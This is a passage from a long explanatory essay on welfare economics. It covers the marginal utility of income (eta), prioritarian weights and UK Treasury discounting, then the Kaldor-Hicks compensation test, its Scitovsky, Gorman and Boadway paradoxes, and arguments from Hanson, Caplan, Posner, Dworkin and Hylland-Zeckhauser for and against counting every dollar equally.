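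In a 1938 article, Robbins repeated a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but saw no scientific way to prove him wrong. He still thought governments should usually treat people as if they had equal capacities for satisfaction, but he argued that this is an ethical assumption and that economists should not present it as a finding.

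Most work on eta assumes, in some form, that everyone has the same utility function. Ann would then get as much utility from Bob's income as he does, so one curve describes them both. Without that assumption, the comparison between them depends on where the analyst lines up their curves.

Suppose Cleo and Dan each live on $25,000, and that eta is 1 for Cleo and 2 for Dan. One common approach is to choose two reference incomes, say $20,000 and $200,000, and assume that Cleo and Dan would be equally well off at each. An extra dollar then adds about twice as much to Dan's wellbeing as to Cleo's. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) proposed instead picking a single point, such as the poverty line, and assuming that two people there are equally well off and would gain equally from another dollar. If that point is $20,000, the extra dollar adds 20 per cent less to Dan's wellbeing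 than to Cleo's. The dollar should go to Dan under the first approach and to Cleo under the second, and nothing that either of them does could show which approach is right.

How much an extra dollar adds to someone's wellbeing also depends on circumstances other than income. Hammitt expects money to add less for people in poor health if insurance covers their treatment, because illness limits what they can enjoy. If they have to pay for the treatment themselves, money may add more. Older people usually have fewer years left to pay for and fewer children to support, so a dollar may add less for them than for younger people on the same income. An eta that depends only on income doesn't account for these differences. Hammitt nevertheless advises analysts to use characteristics they can observe, such as health, and not to guess who is better at turning money into happiness.

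### Whether gains to the worse off count extra

Even if we knew how much a dollar adds to each person's wellbeing, we would still have to decide whether equal gains in wellbeing matter equally. Acland and Greenberg treat measuring the gains as a technical problem for economists and weighing them as a moral one. The distinction is useful, although if Hammitt is right, measuring the gains also calls for judgement.

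A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's levels of wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes, and the answer to the moral question depends on which rule is used. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, so a one-unit gain counts the same whoever receives it. They favour giving a dollar to a poor person rather than a rich one only because they think it adds more to the poor person's wellbeing. Prioritarians also give extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off. They apply a function *g* that rises more and more slowly as wellbeing increases, and then add up the results.

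If *u*′ is the marginal utility of money, an extra dollar has a social value of *u*′ for a utilitarian and *g*′(*u*) times *u*′ for a prioritarian. A utilitarian has to know only who gains more, while a prioritarian also has to know who is worse off to begin with.

In August 2025, Layard and Oparina commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,068 British adults. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how people in the UK typically answer. They then rated the importance of raising someone by each one-point step above 3, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the step from 2 to 3 was set at 100. The median rating was 80 for the step from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10.

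Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with an inequality aversion of 0.48, meaning that the value of a one-point gain falls by about 0.48 per cent when a person's life satisfaction is 1 per cent higher. A utilitarian would use zero. The weights can change a decision. Raising the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3 scores 100,000, while raising that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9 scores 75,000.

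This 0.48 concerns the value of wellbeing, not of money, so it is not an estimate of eta. A prioritarian would use both. Suppose eta is 1, Ann's life satisfaction is 6 and Bob's is 8. A dollar adds ten times as much to Ann's wellbeing as to Bob's, and adjusting for the public's inequality aversion raises the ratio to about 11.5. This moral adjustment is small because Ann and Bob differ much less in life satisfaction than in income.

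The survey's exact figure is somewhat uncertain. A fifth of the respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and they tended to give every step the same rating, which may have lowered the estimate. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, inequality aversion was 0.61. The rating scale may have raised the estimate, because the lowest step was set at 100, the top of the scale, so nobody could say that a later step mattered more.

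The method of questioning makes an even bigger difference. Cooper and colleagues (2026) offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 by their results, depending on how the results are combined, and about 50 by Layard and Oparina's. Some of that gap may come from the same ambiguity as in Ann's choice of job, since a person who avoids a gamble may be cautious about their own life rather than expressing a view about fairness to others.

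Even when the weights are left to judgement, they have to come from a consistent social welfare function to avoid circular rankings. Hammitt cites a result by Sher (2024) that governments that weight people by whatever characteristics seem to justify it can end up ranking policy A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### The UK Treasury's two values

Governments still have to choose a value for eta, and in early 2026 the UK Treasury was using two. When it adjusted for people's incomes, it weighted gains and losses using an eta of 1.3. It used 1.0 to compare benefits in different years, according to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). *Discounting* lists both the 1.3 from life satisfaction and Groom and Maddison's 1.5 among the available estimates. Eta affects the discount rate because people in the future will probably be richer. With consumption growing by 2 per cent a year, an eta of 1 contributed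 2 percentage points to the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent.

In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes, within a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. The pooled British estimate pointed to 1.5, but they gave less weight to its evidence from insurance and saving, which concerns private choices. Experts mostly recommended lower values. In one survey of economists, the mean was 1.35 and the median was 1. Freeman and Groom describe 1.25 as a deliberate choice rather than the result of any single method, and defend using one value for both purposes as a simplification. Values across their range give similar weights to people with similar incomes, but not to the very rich and the very poor.

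The government has since cut its headline discount rate to 3 per cent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The lower rate does not by itself commit the Treasury to an eta of 1.25. Freeman and Groom's formula gives a rate of 1.875 per cent for risk-free benefits if eta is 1.25, and 1.5 per cent if it is 1. They recommended 2 per cent after looking at bond yields, surveys and other countries' practice, and then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. The Treasury could therefore reach 3 per cent with either value of eta by changing the weight it gives to the other evidence.

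## What does the Kaldor-Hicks test ask, and are its answers consistent?

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks devised their test in the late 1930s so that economists could judge policies without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Lionel Robbins had argued that no observation could support such comparisons. If he was right, economists seemed able to recommend only Pareto improvements, and almost no policy is a Pareto improvement.

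The dispute was over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call this a net gain only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Robbins held that economists had no justification for doing so. On that view, economists could not endorse even free trade. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) admitted that he had recently agreed with the sceptics, but he now feared that their position would become an excuse for dodging live issues and would lead to "the euthanasia of our science".

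### Could the winners pay the losers?

Kaldor replied in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary. Suppose repeal cost the landlords £10 million a year and was worth £13 million a year to people who bought bread. The government could tax the bread buyers £10 million and give it to the landlords. The landlords would then be no worse off, and the buyers would still be £3 million ahead. Showing this doesn't require knowing whether a pound means more to a landlord than to a labourer. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* (1998), an entry in a dictionary of economics and law, quotes Kaldor's view that whether the landlords should actually get the money is "a political question" on which economists have no special authority.

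Hicks compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could ignore them and use his own thermometer, which Hicks thought was the method of a prophet. He could average the readings, but he would need weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set to another. Hicks remarked that even equal weights are "just one possible system", and that Marshall had ignored differences in the marginal utility of money that his own principles required him to count. Kaldor looked only for changes that every thermometer could register as a rise once the winners had paid compensation.

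Hicks was more concerned than Kaldor about leaving losers uncompensated. He did not think they should always receive compensation, but he wrote that past reforms had left behind "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a practical way of compensating the losers, and to count any production lost through the taxes this required. He expected that they would therefore reject many reforms with small gains. Modern cost-benefit analysts mostly follow Kaldor and ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers.

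Hicks later gave the test a second form, which asks whether the losers could pay the winners to give up the change. For a change from state X to state Y, the two versions are:

- **Kaldor's version:** the change passes if, once in Y, people could redistribute what they have so that nobody is worse off than in X and someone is better off.
- **Hicks's version:** the change passes unless, while still in X, people could redistribute what they have so that nobody is worse off than they would be in Y and someone is better off.

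A change therefore passes Hicks's version exactly when the opposite change fails Kaldor's. "The Kaldor-Hicks test" usually means Kaldor's version alone.

In practice, analysts compare sums of money, and the two versions of the test use different sums. A change passes if the winners' total in the table is larger than the losers'.

| Version | Winners' total | Losers' total |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldor | The most they would pay to get the change | The least they would take to put up with it |
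| Hicks | The least they would take to go without the change | The most they would pay to prevent it |

A change passes Kaldor's version of the test when total willingness to pay is positive, counting what a loser would have to receive as a negative amount. Economists call each person's signed amount their compensating variation. Hicks's version uses equivalent variations instead. Lozada (2024) shows in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* that reversing a change swaps the two. For example, what Ann would pay to get a park is also what she would pay to keep it if someone proposed taking it away.

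### A change that passes in both directions

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's version. A small example is enough. In state X, Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one litre of milk. In state Y, Ann has one loaf and Ben has two litres. Both of them like to have some of each, and each person's utility is

√(loaves) + √(litres).

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
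|---|---|---|
| State X: Ann has 2 loaves, Ben has 1 litre | 1.41 | 1 |
| State Y: Ann has 1 loaf, Ben has 2 litres | 1 | 1.41 |
| Y's goods, after Ben gives Ann 1 litre | 2 | 1 |
| X's goods, after Ann gives Ben 1 loaf | 1 | 2 |

Going from X to Y makes Ben better off and Ann worse off. But in Y, Ben could give Ann a litre of milk. She would then have a utility of 2, up from 1.41 in X, and Ben would have the same litre he started with. The change passes. (If Ben gave her slightly less than a litre, both of them would be strictly better off than in X.)

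Now suppose they are in Y and someone proposes going back to X. Ann would gain and Ben would lose. But in X, Ann could give Ben a loaf. He would then have a utility of 2, compared with 1.41 in Y, and she would have one loaf, the same as in Y. The move back to X therefore passes the test too. A government that followed Kaldor's version could go back and forth forever, recording a gain each time, without Ann or Ben ever receiving compensation.

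Both changes fail Hicks's version of the test, because in each state the person who would lose from the change could pay the other person to forgo it. Since both changes pass Kaldor's version, neither version shows which state is better.

The utility numbers only rank each person's options, so anyone who prefers a loaf and a litre to two loaves or two litres would produce the same result. In Scitovsky's own example, each state's goods were already distributed efficiently, so Ann and Ben could not both gain by trading. The two states contained different goods, and which collection looked bigger depended on who had most of it. *Welfare Economics* compares this to a familiar problem with price indexes. Whether a country's output has grown can depend on whether a statistician uses old or new prices, and the distribution of goods affects those prices.

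### Repairs that leave gaps

Scitovsky proposed a double test, in which a change has to pass Kaldor's version and its reversal has to fail it. This is the same as passing both Kaldor's version and Hicks's. In Ann and Ben's case, neither X nor Y now counts as better, so the test no longer favors switching back and forth between them. But it also leaves more pairs of policies unranked, as Choi points out in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (2023).

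The double test can still produce a cycle among three policies. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that policy P can beat Q and Q can beat R without P beating R. Suppose the goods cannot be divided, so that each of three policies allows only one payment of compensation. This gives six possible outcomes, which Ann and Ben each rank from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

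| Policy | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| P | Ann 1, Ben 5 | Ann 4, Ben 4 |
| Q | Ann 3, Ben 3 | Ann 6, Ben 2 |
| R | Ann 5, Ben 1 | Ann 2, Ben 6 |

If Q is in force, a change to P passes, because with compensation both people would prefer P to Q. The change back fails, because Ben has 5 under P and never gets more than 3 under Q. So P beats Q by the double test. Q also beats R, because Q with compensation is better for both than R, and nothing under R is better for both than Q. But R with compensation is better for both than P, and nothing under P gives Ann the 5 she has under R, so R beats P and the ranking is circular.

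The bread and milk example also shows a more disturbing problem. Suppose that, starting from state X, Ann takes Ben's milk. She now has two loaves and a litre, and Ben has nothing. She could give him half of everything, which would leave each of them with a utility of 1.71, and both would prefer that to X. So taking the milk passes Kaldor's version. Reversing the change fails it, because no division of the goods would compensate Ann for losing any of them. Taking Ben's milk therefore also passes the double test, as would Ben taking Ann's bread.

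Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that Scitovsky still compared single outcomes. Samuelson thought an economist should compare everything that each state makes possible. The goods are the same before and after Ann takes the milk, so society's possibilities are the same too. Each state has a utility-possibility frontier, a curve showing the most utility Ben could have at every level of Ann's utility, given the best possible division of the goods. By Samuelson's criterion, state Y is better than X only if Y's frontier lies entirely outside X's.

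For Ann and Ben we can work the frontiers out. With their tastes, an efficient division gives each person the same share of the bread as of the milk. If Ann gets a share *s* of everything in state X, her utility is √*s* × (√2 + 1) and Ben's is √(1 − *s*) × (√2 + 1). Squaring and adding gives

(Ann's utility)² + (Ben's utility)² = (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83.

State Y has one loaf and two litres instead of two loaves and one litre, which gives the same equation. The two states therefore offer Ann and Ben the same possibilities, and neither state is better until somebody decides how to share the goods. Kaldor's version of the test went wrong because it compared the best distribution of one state's goods with a poor distribution of the other's.

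Samuelson's criterion cannot produce circular rankings, because if one frontier lies outside a second, and the second lies outside a third, then the first also lies outside the third. But applying it requires far more information than any analyst has, and it gives no answer when two frontiers cross. Samuelson also showed that national income cannot replace the missing information. Even if a country's new output is worth more than its old output at the new prices, its frontier may not have moved outwards everywhere.

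In 1950, the economist Ian Little proposed that a change should also have to lead to a satisfactory distribution, because he worried that repeated use of compensation tests might gradually reduce the purchasing power of the poor. This condition would block Ann from taking the milk, but it requires the kind of judgement that Kaldor had hoped to leave to politicians.

### When the sum is positive and there is nothing to gain

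Scitovsky's paradox concerns goods that people could transfer to one another. Cost-benefit analysts add up amounts of money instead, and in 1974 Robin Boadway found that these sums can give the wrong answer even when the Kaldor-Hicks test does not.

Suppose Ann now spends three-quarters of her income on bread and a quarter on milk, whatever the prices. Ben does the opposite. There are always 100 loaves of bread and 100 litres of milk. The only thing that changes is which of the two is rich, and prices adjust so that together they buy everything.

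| | Prices | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is rich | Bread £5, milk £3 | £600: 90 loaves, 50 litres | £200: 10 loaves, 50 litres |
| Ben is rich | Bread £3, milk £5 | £200: 50 loaves, 10 litres | £600: 50 loaves, 90 litres |

In both rows the same loaves and milk are efficiently divided between Ann and Ben, so no change from one row to the other could make both people better off, with or without compensation. If the change makes Ben rich, Ann would need about £465 at the new prices to be as well off as before. She has £200, so her loss is £265. Ben would need only £258 and has £600, so he could give up £342. The total is a gain of £77. By symmetry, changing back also gives a gain of £77, so an analyst would record a gain from moving money in either direction.

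The £77 appears because the calculation holds prices fixed. Bread is cheap when Ben is rich because Ann, who likes it most, has little to spend. If Ben really paid her £265, she would spend most of it on bread, the price would rise, and the money would no longer be enough.

This case is not unusual. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) proved that the sum of compensating variations is never negative for a change between two efficient states of such an economy, and that it is positive whenever relative prices change and people buy more of what has become cheaper. If governments can make transfers without cost, a positive sum is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. Contradictory results can be ruled out only if all households have almost identical tastes of a special kind, a condition that Blackorby and Donaldson say no real economy meets.

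Adding up equivalent variations is safer in one respect, because a positive sum guarantees that a change passes the compensation test, as long as the test's rankings aren't circular (Morisugi 1983, *Transport Benefits*). For Ann and Ben the sum is −£77 in both directions, so both changes are correctly rejected. Lozada tried to avoid prices by valuing goods in terms of other goods, which removes Boadway's paradox but not the other paradoxes. In one of his examples, applying Kaldor's version of the test twice justifies taking everything from one person, and applying Hicks's version twice to the same economy justifies taking almost everything from the other.

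### Whoever has it keeps it

Even with fixed prices, the test's result can depend on who owns what at the start. Suppose Ann has an income of $20,000 a year and Bob has $200,000, and both have logarithmic utility. There is a single course of medical treatment, which would add 1.0 to Ann's utility or 0.1 to Bob's.

| | Gain in utility | Would pay to get it | Would accept to give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
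| Ann | 1.0 | $12,642 | $34,366 |
| Bob | 0.1 | $19,033 | $21,034 |

If Ann has the treatment, Bob would pay up to $19,033 for it, but she wouldn't part with it for less than $34,366. If Bob has it, Ann would pay up to $12,642, but he wants at least $21,034. Under Kaldor's version of the test, a transfer fails in either direction because the person gaining the treatment can't pay enough to compensate the person losing it. Under Hicks's version, a transfer passes in either direction because the person losing the treatment can't pay the other enough to forgo it. This is the reverse of the pattern in the bread and milk example. Samuelson's criterion gives no ranking either, because the two frontiers cross.

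If nobody has the treatment yet and a hospital gives it to the highest bidder, Bob gets it. If the hospital instead asks how much money each of them would accept to go without it, Ann has the stronger claim. The facts about Ann and Bob are the same in all of these cases, and she gains ten times as much from the treatment as he does.

Legal scholars have a starker version, which Choi takes from Duncan Kennedy. Two people are stranded in a desert with one glass of water that will save a life. Whoever is holding the glass would not sell it for any sum, so the efficient owner is whoever happened to pick it up.

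Ownership decides the result in a wide range of cases. If Ann's gain stays at 1.0 and Bob's varies, he could buy the treatment from her only if his gain was above about 0.19. She could buy it from him only if his gain was below about 0.06, so her gain has to be at least about sixteen times his. Between those two values, whoever owns the treatment keeps it.

The width of that range comes from the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. With logarithmic utility, willingness to accept is exactly *e*^*b* times willingness to pay, where *b* is the gain in utility. A gain of 0.01 makes them differ by 1 per cent, and a gain of 0.1 by about 11 per cent. Ann's gain is 1.0, so she would need to be paid 2.7 times as much to give it up as she would pay to get it. Income doesn't enter the formula directly, but the same treatment, house or job tends to make a larger difference to a poor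 person's life, and when it does, the ratio is larger.

Ann can be rational and still have two very different amounts. As with the clean well, her means limit what she can pay but not what she could accept, which is why Lozada prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". Lozada also cites a 1991 proof by Michael Hanemann that the two amounts can be very far apart for perfectly consistent consumers. Many environmental economics textbooks nevertheless treat a large gap as a psychological quirk, in which people grow attached to things because they own them. People do seem to behave like that, and it probably widens the gap in surveys and experiments.

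An analyst therefore can't apply the test until someone has settled who has a right to what. *Welfare Economics* gives the example of a small airline whose planes disturb a wealthy suburb. If the airline has a right to fly there, the residents may be able to pay it to stop. If everyone agrees that people have a right to peace and quiet, the law stops the planes and there is nothing to compensate. According to the article, the test applies only where the law is neutral between the two sides. Without a limit of this kind, the money a would-be burglar would accept to stay at home would count as a cost of preventing burglary.

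### Are reversals too rare to matter?

The test spread despite these results. *Efficiently Unequal* (2024), a history of the idea, traces it from Europe in the 1930s to a revival in America in the 1970s and into policy in the Global South by the early twenty-first century. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, complain that specialists have long known about the contradictions, but almost no law and economics textbooks even hint at them.

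One defence is that the test rarely gives contradictory answers. The philosopher Jules Coleman had used the quantities in the bread and milk example to argue that the test was useless for making decisions. In *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012), Richard Just, Andrew Schmitz and Richard Zerbe replied that both of his states were bad starting points. Ann has only bread and Ben has only milk, so they should trade. Once they have traded in state X, no division of Y's goods would make both of them better off, and the reversal disappears. It also disappears if the winner actually compensates the loser. The University of Washington announced the work in February 2012 as *Decades old riddle in economics solved*.

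That is a good answer to Coleman's example. They also claimed, more generally, that when an economy's productive capacity stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. Most policies concern goods that people buy more of as they get richer, so the paradox seemed harmless.

The claim was wrong, because the reversal above happens even though Ann and Ben, with their square-root utility, would both buy more bread and more milk if they had more income. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2013) withdrew the claim in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*. They explained that their proof relied on a relationship between willingness to pay and willingness to accept that need not hold once production can change. They still considered reversals very unlikely, but now because a reversal would require one person's luxury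 to be the other's necessity. They wrote that a reversal could not happen if both people always divided their spending in the same proportions at given prices.

This condition is also too strict. Ann and Ben in Boadway's paradox do divide their spending in fixed proportions. Suppose Ann starts out rich and the economy can produce one more loaf for every litre it gives up.

| Goods available | Actual division | A division that both would prefer after a change to the other row's goods |
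|---|---|---|
| 100 loaves, 100 litres | Ann 90 and 50, Ben 10 and 50 | Ann 97 and 43, Ben 13 and 47 |
| 110 loaves, 90 litres | Ann 55 and 9, Ben 55 and 81 | Ann 50 and 13, Ben 50 and 87 |

In each pair, the number of loaves comes first. The change to more bread passes the test because Ann is rich and likes bread. The last column shows how both could gain from it. But if the change also makes Ben rich instead of Ann, going back to more milk passes too. Neither has unusual tastes. The reversal requires only that people like different things and that the policy shifts a lot of income from one to the other.

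Most regulations don't do this, so Just and colleagues are probably right that Scitovsky's reversals are rare in everyday work, though for a different reason than they gave. They also say that analysts almost never encounter one. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an ordinary appraisal values a change in only one direction and doesn't check whether reversing it would also pass.

Just and colleagues make a further argument about new technology. If a project can be built at any scale, a government can choose from a whole range of intermediate versions, rather than between two states whose possibilities cross, and looking for the best version avoids the problem. This works for the height of a flood wall, but not for Ann and Bob's treatment, which only one of them can have. Just and colleagues also leave Boadway's paradox aside, mentioning the use of summed money amounts only as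 a separate concern.

Choi defends the test against critics such as Neil Buchanan and Michael Dorf, who say that efficiency is circular because the analyst decides what the law should be using prices and incomes that themselves depend on the law. They argue that it makes no sense to ask for the efficient number of sport-utility vehicles in America, since the vehicles became common there mainly because of fuel-economy rules from the 1980s. Choi replies that the analyst can hold everything else constant and reach a definite answer, though the calculation may be difficult. For example, a safety agency considering devices to stop these vehicles from rolling over can take the vehicles, existing laws and current incomes as given, and compare the costs and benefits of the devices.

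Choi also separates the Kaldor-Hicks test from the practice of adding up money. The test compares two fully described worlds, in which people could pay compensation in any goods they like, so it needs no special starting point. He concedes that the glass of water example shows that sums of money do need one, and he considers these sums useful only as a rough guide to wellbeing.

So the reply does answer the charge of meaninglessness. An agency asks a clear question when it asks whether, given today's laws and incomes, winners would pay more for a particular rule than losers would need to accept it. But the test's answers can each be definite and still contradict one another, as "keep the treatment with Ann" and "keep it with Bob" do. Saying that the test needs no baseline doesn't remove this difficulty, because Kaldor's version takes what people actually have in the old state as its starting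 point and compares it with everything possible in the new one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the change. A rule that adds a few dollars to the price of a car hardly moves relative prices, and what people would pay is nearly the same as what they would accept, so all versions of the test give much the same answer. Feldman says that applied economists have to hope that price changes are not too large, and then "make a leap of faith".

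Kaldor started with the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread, a large part of what poor families bought, and which put landlords' incomes in conflict with everyone else's. Trade is still the textbook use of his argument. In a later paper on free trade, Glick and Lozada cite a 2012 survey in which none of a panel of prominent economists disagreed that free trade improves efficiency and brings long-run gains larger than any losses. The panel may well have been right. But an economist can't show this for such a large reform by adding up what the winners would pay and subtracting what the losers would need in compensation, because, as Boadway showed, that sum can be positive even when there is nothing to gain.

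## Why do some economists count every dollar the same?

Most economists who add up willingness to pay know that a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but they count every dollar equally for four main reasons. Some expect gains and losses to even out over many decisions. Some think an adviser should help people get what they want without judging whose wants matter more. Others have treated wealth as worth pursuing in itself. The fourth reason, which is the hardest to answer, is that governments should help the poor through taxes and choose everything else by its total benefit.

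### Do gains and losses even out?

A worker who loses a job because of one reform may get cheaper food because of another. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a country kept adopting efficient policies, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time. Ian Little replied in 1950 that nothing guarantees that people who lose from one policy will gain from others.

The economist Robin Hanson made a statistical version of the argument in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, an April 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose everyone agrees in advance to follow cost-benefit analysis on many topics, with cash compensation wherever it is cheap to arrange. Economists will misjudge what some people gain or lose. But unless their errors are strongly correlated, the law of large numbers makes it more likely with each added topic that everyone will gain overall. Hanson concedes that a person could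 still lose if decisions on topic after topic hurt them more than economists expect.

Even perfect estimates of willingness to pay can consistently favour the same people. Suppose a council makes many decisions, each between a small benefit for Ann and one for Bob, whose income is ten times hers. Their gains in utility vary at random over the same range, starting from zero, and an extra dollar gives Ann ten times as much utility as it gives Bob. If the council goes by willingness to pay, Ann wins only when her gain in utility is more than ten times Bob's, which happens in about 5 per cent of decisions. She gets about 13 per cent of the utility she could expect if the council tossed a coin each time. Making more decisions only makes this result more certain, though cash compensation could correct it.

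The argument works better for policies that don't systematically favour the rich. Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), gives the example of a factory whose pollution reduces a neighbouring laundromat's profits by a dollar. The laundromat's owner, whether rich or poor, would pay up to a dollar to stop it. Liscow calls such policies neutral and thinks their effects may plausibly even out across many decisions. He thinks this is implausible for policies that provide things the rich will pay more for.

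### The millionaire cannibal

Hanson and another economist, Bryan Caplan, debated efficiency in public on 14 April 2009. In an opening statement reprinted in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate* (Caplan, 2024), Caplan imagined a world with only a slave trader, 10,000 orphans whom the trader owns, and a millionaire cannibal called Hannibal. The trader wants money, Hannibal wants to eat the orphans, and the orphans have nothing to bid. The efficient outcome is for Hannibal to buy them all and eat them. Caplan concluded that any moral theory with this implication is false.

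Caplan preferred to start from ordinary moral judgements, for example that attacking people or taking their property is normally wrong, and then use economics to check whether an exception is justified.

Some readers of Caplan's account of the debate objected that the orphans own their lives and wouldn't sell them at any price. Caplan answered that efficiency analysis can start from any status quo, including one with slaves. He was right about the arithmetic, whose result depends on who owns what at the start, as in the example of the glass of water in the desert.

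Hanson replied that he had never claimed that every individual efficient decision is morally right or raises total utility. He endorses efficiency as a single large deal that covers many topics over a long time. This weakens Caplan's argument, because one terrible case can't refute a claim about the long run. But the orphans would have no reason to accept the deal, because they have nothing to bid on any topic and can't gain from later decisions once Hannibal has eaten them.

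Caplan also doubted that everyone would gain in the real world. In a post on Econlib (2009), he cited an elderly, childless misanthrope who may not live long enough to benefit, and guessed that at least 10 per cent of people would lose overall. Hanson preferred to ask how many people could reasonably expect to lose if they had to decide at age ten. He guessed less than 1 per cent, "if we compensated for a few simple and obvious factors". Neither figure is based on data, and Hanson's depends heavily on the compensation. A ten-year-old already knows whether the family is poor, so family income would presumably be one of the factors to compensate for.

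### Helping people get what they want

Hanson also defends efficiency as a standard for advisers. People in a dispute can often find a deal that is better for all of them than continuing to fight, but they need an adviser whom every side trusts. An adviser who gave extra weight to one side's gains would lose that trust. In Hanson's view, economists can fill this role because they estimate what each person would pay for a proposed deal, add up the amounts, and let people decide for themselves what they want.

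Arnold Harberger had asked economists to adopt a similar convention in *Three Basic Postulates for Applied Welfare Economics* (1971). He proposed that they measure a good's value to a buyer by what the buyer would pay and its cost to a supplier by what the supplier would accept, and that they normally add up everyone's gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Harberger thought distribution mattered, but that economists had no special qualification to judge it and needed a common standard for the rest of their work. National income statistics follow the same convention, since they count a dollar of income equally whoever earns it.

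If every dollar counts the same, two analysts with different politics should arrive at the same total, and politicians can then apply their own views about who deserves help. Analysts who choose their own weights can more easily reach the answer they prefer, because a modest change in eta can greatly change the result.

But a shared convention can still favour some people over others. Hanson claimed that efficiency gets "us all more of what we want". Caplan (2010) objected that it is equally well suited to hurting people who don't want the efficient outcome. Which of these happens depends on whether people can refuse. If a deal needs Ann's consent, the other side must offer her something, but a council that simply builds whatever has the highest total doesn't have to.

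Hanson's deals also take existing inequality as given. He criticizes majority voting partly because it can "poorly reflect an unequal status quo". This is realistic about bargaining, because rich people have little reason to accept a deal that ignores their advantages. It explains why they might insist on counting dollars equally, but not why a government that cares about everyone's wellbeing should do so.

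The economist David Friedman defends efficiency, but argues in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* (2022) that calling a change an improvement when the losers aren't compensated always requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The Kaldor-Hicks test just makes that comparison less obvious. Friedman prefers Marshall's justification, that differences in what a dollar means to people usually average out when a change affects many of them. This is a factual claim, so an analyst can check it by looking at the incomes of the winners and losers. It may well hold for a tax on tea, but not for a choice between bus stops and a road to a marina.

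### Wealth as a goal in itself

The American legal scholar Richard Posner went further in the late 1970s and argued that judges should try to maximise society's wealth. By wealth he meant the money value of everything people have, measured by what they would pay for things they don't own and accept to give up things they do. By this definition, a person who badly wants something but has no money does not value it at all.

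Posner accepted this implication. In one of his examples, a poor family's child will have dwarfism without a scarce growth hormone, and a rich family wants the hormone to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. Posner counts the hormone as more valuable to the rich family because that family can pay for it.

Posner still thought wealth was a better goal than utility. People usually get rich by producing things that others will pay for, so a society that pursues wealth rewards work and cooperation. A utilitarian may have to count the pleasure a thief gets from stolen goods, whereas under Posner's rule anyone who wants another person's property has to buy it.

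In 1980 Posner added an argument from consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, he argued, drivers accept the risk of going uncompensated after some accidents if the law that creates this risk also makes their insurance cheaper.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied with an example in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for the book on the off chance of reading it one day. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without any payment, society's wealth rises by $1. Dworkin saw no improvement. Derek has lost more than Amartya has gained, he has not consented, and nobody has an extra dollar to spend.

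Dworkin's example shows that wealth in Posner's sense is not valuable in itself. It can still be useful, since a richer country can afford more medicine, but how useful depends on who gets the medicine. The argument from consent works better for drivers with similar incomes than for Derek. Someone who already knows they are poor would have good reason to reject a rule that gives things to whoever can pay most.

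### Leave redistribution to taxes

An economist can reject all of these arguments and believe that a dollar matters ten times as much to Ann as to Bob, yet still advise the government to count their dollars equally in every decision except those about taxes and benefits.

Suppose a rule would give everyone with Bob's income $100 and cost everyone with Ann's income $60, and the two groups are the same size. An analyst who gives Ann's dollars ten times the weight would count her loss as $600 and reject the rule. But the government could adopt the rule, tax Bob an extra $80 and give the money to Ann. Each would then be $20 better off than without the rule. Rejecting the rule protects Ann, but it wastes $40 that she and Bob could have shared.

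Higher taxes on the rich can discourage people from earning more, but *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) shows why this doesn't justify rejecting the rule. Under the rule alone, someone who moves up from Ann's income to Bob's gets an extra $160, because they stop losing $60 and start gaining $100. The tax change takes back that $160, because they stop receiving $80 and start paying $80. With both in place, the reward for earning more is the same as if the government had rejected the rule.

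So rejecting the rule for Ann's sake discourages earning just as much as adopting it and taxing Bob, because either way people who earn more don't get the extra $160. The only difference is that rejecting the rule also wastes the $40.

The general proof is short. Let *T*(*z*) be the tax on someone who earns *z*, and let *b*(*z*) be what a new programme is worth to them, which can be negative. The government starts the programme and changes the tax to *T*(*z*) + *b*(*z*). A person who earns *z* is then left with

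*z* − [*T*(*z*) + *b*(*z*)] + *b*(*z*) = *z* − *T*(*z*),

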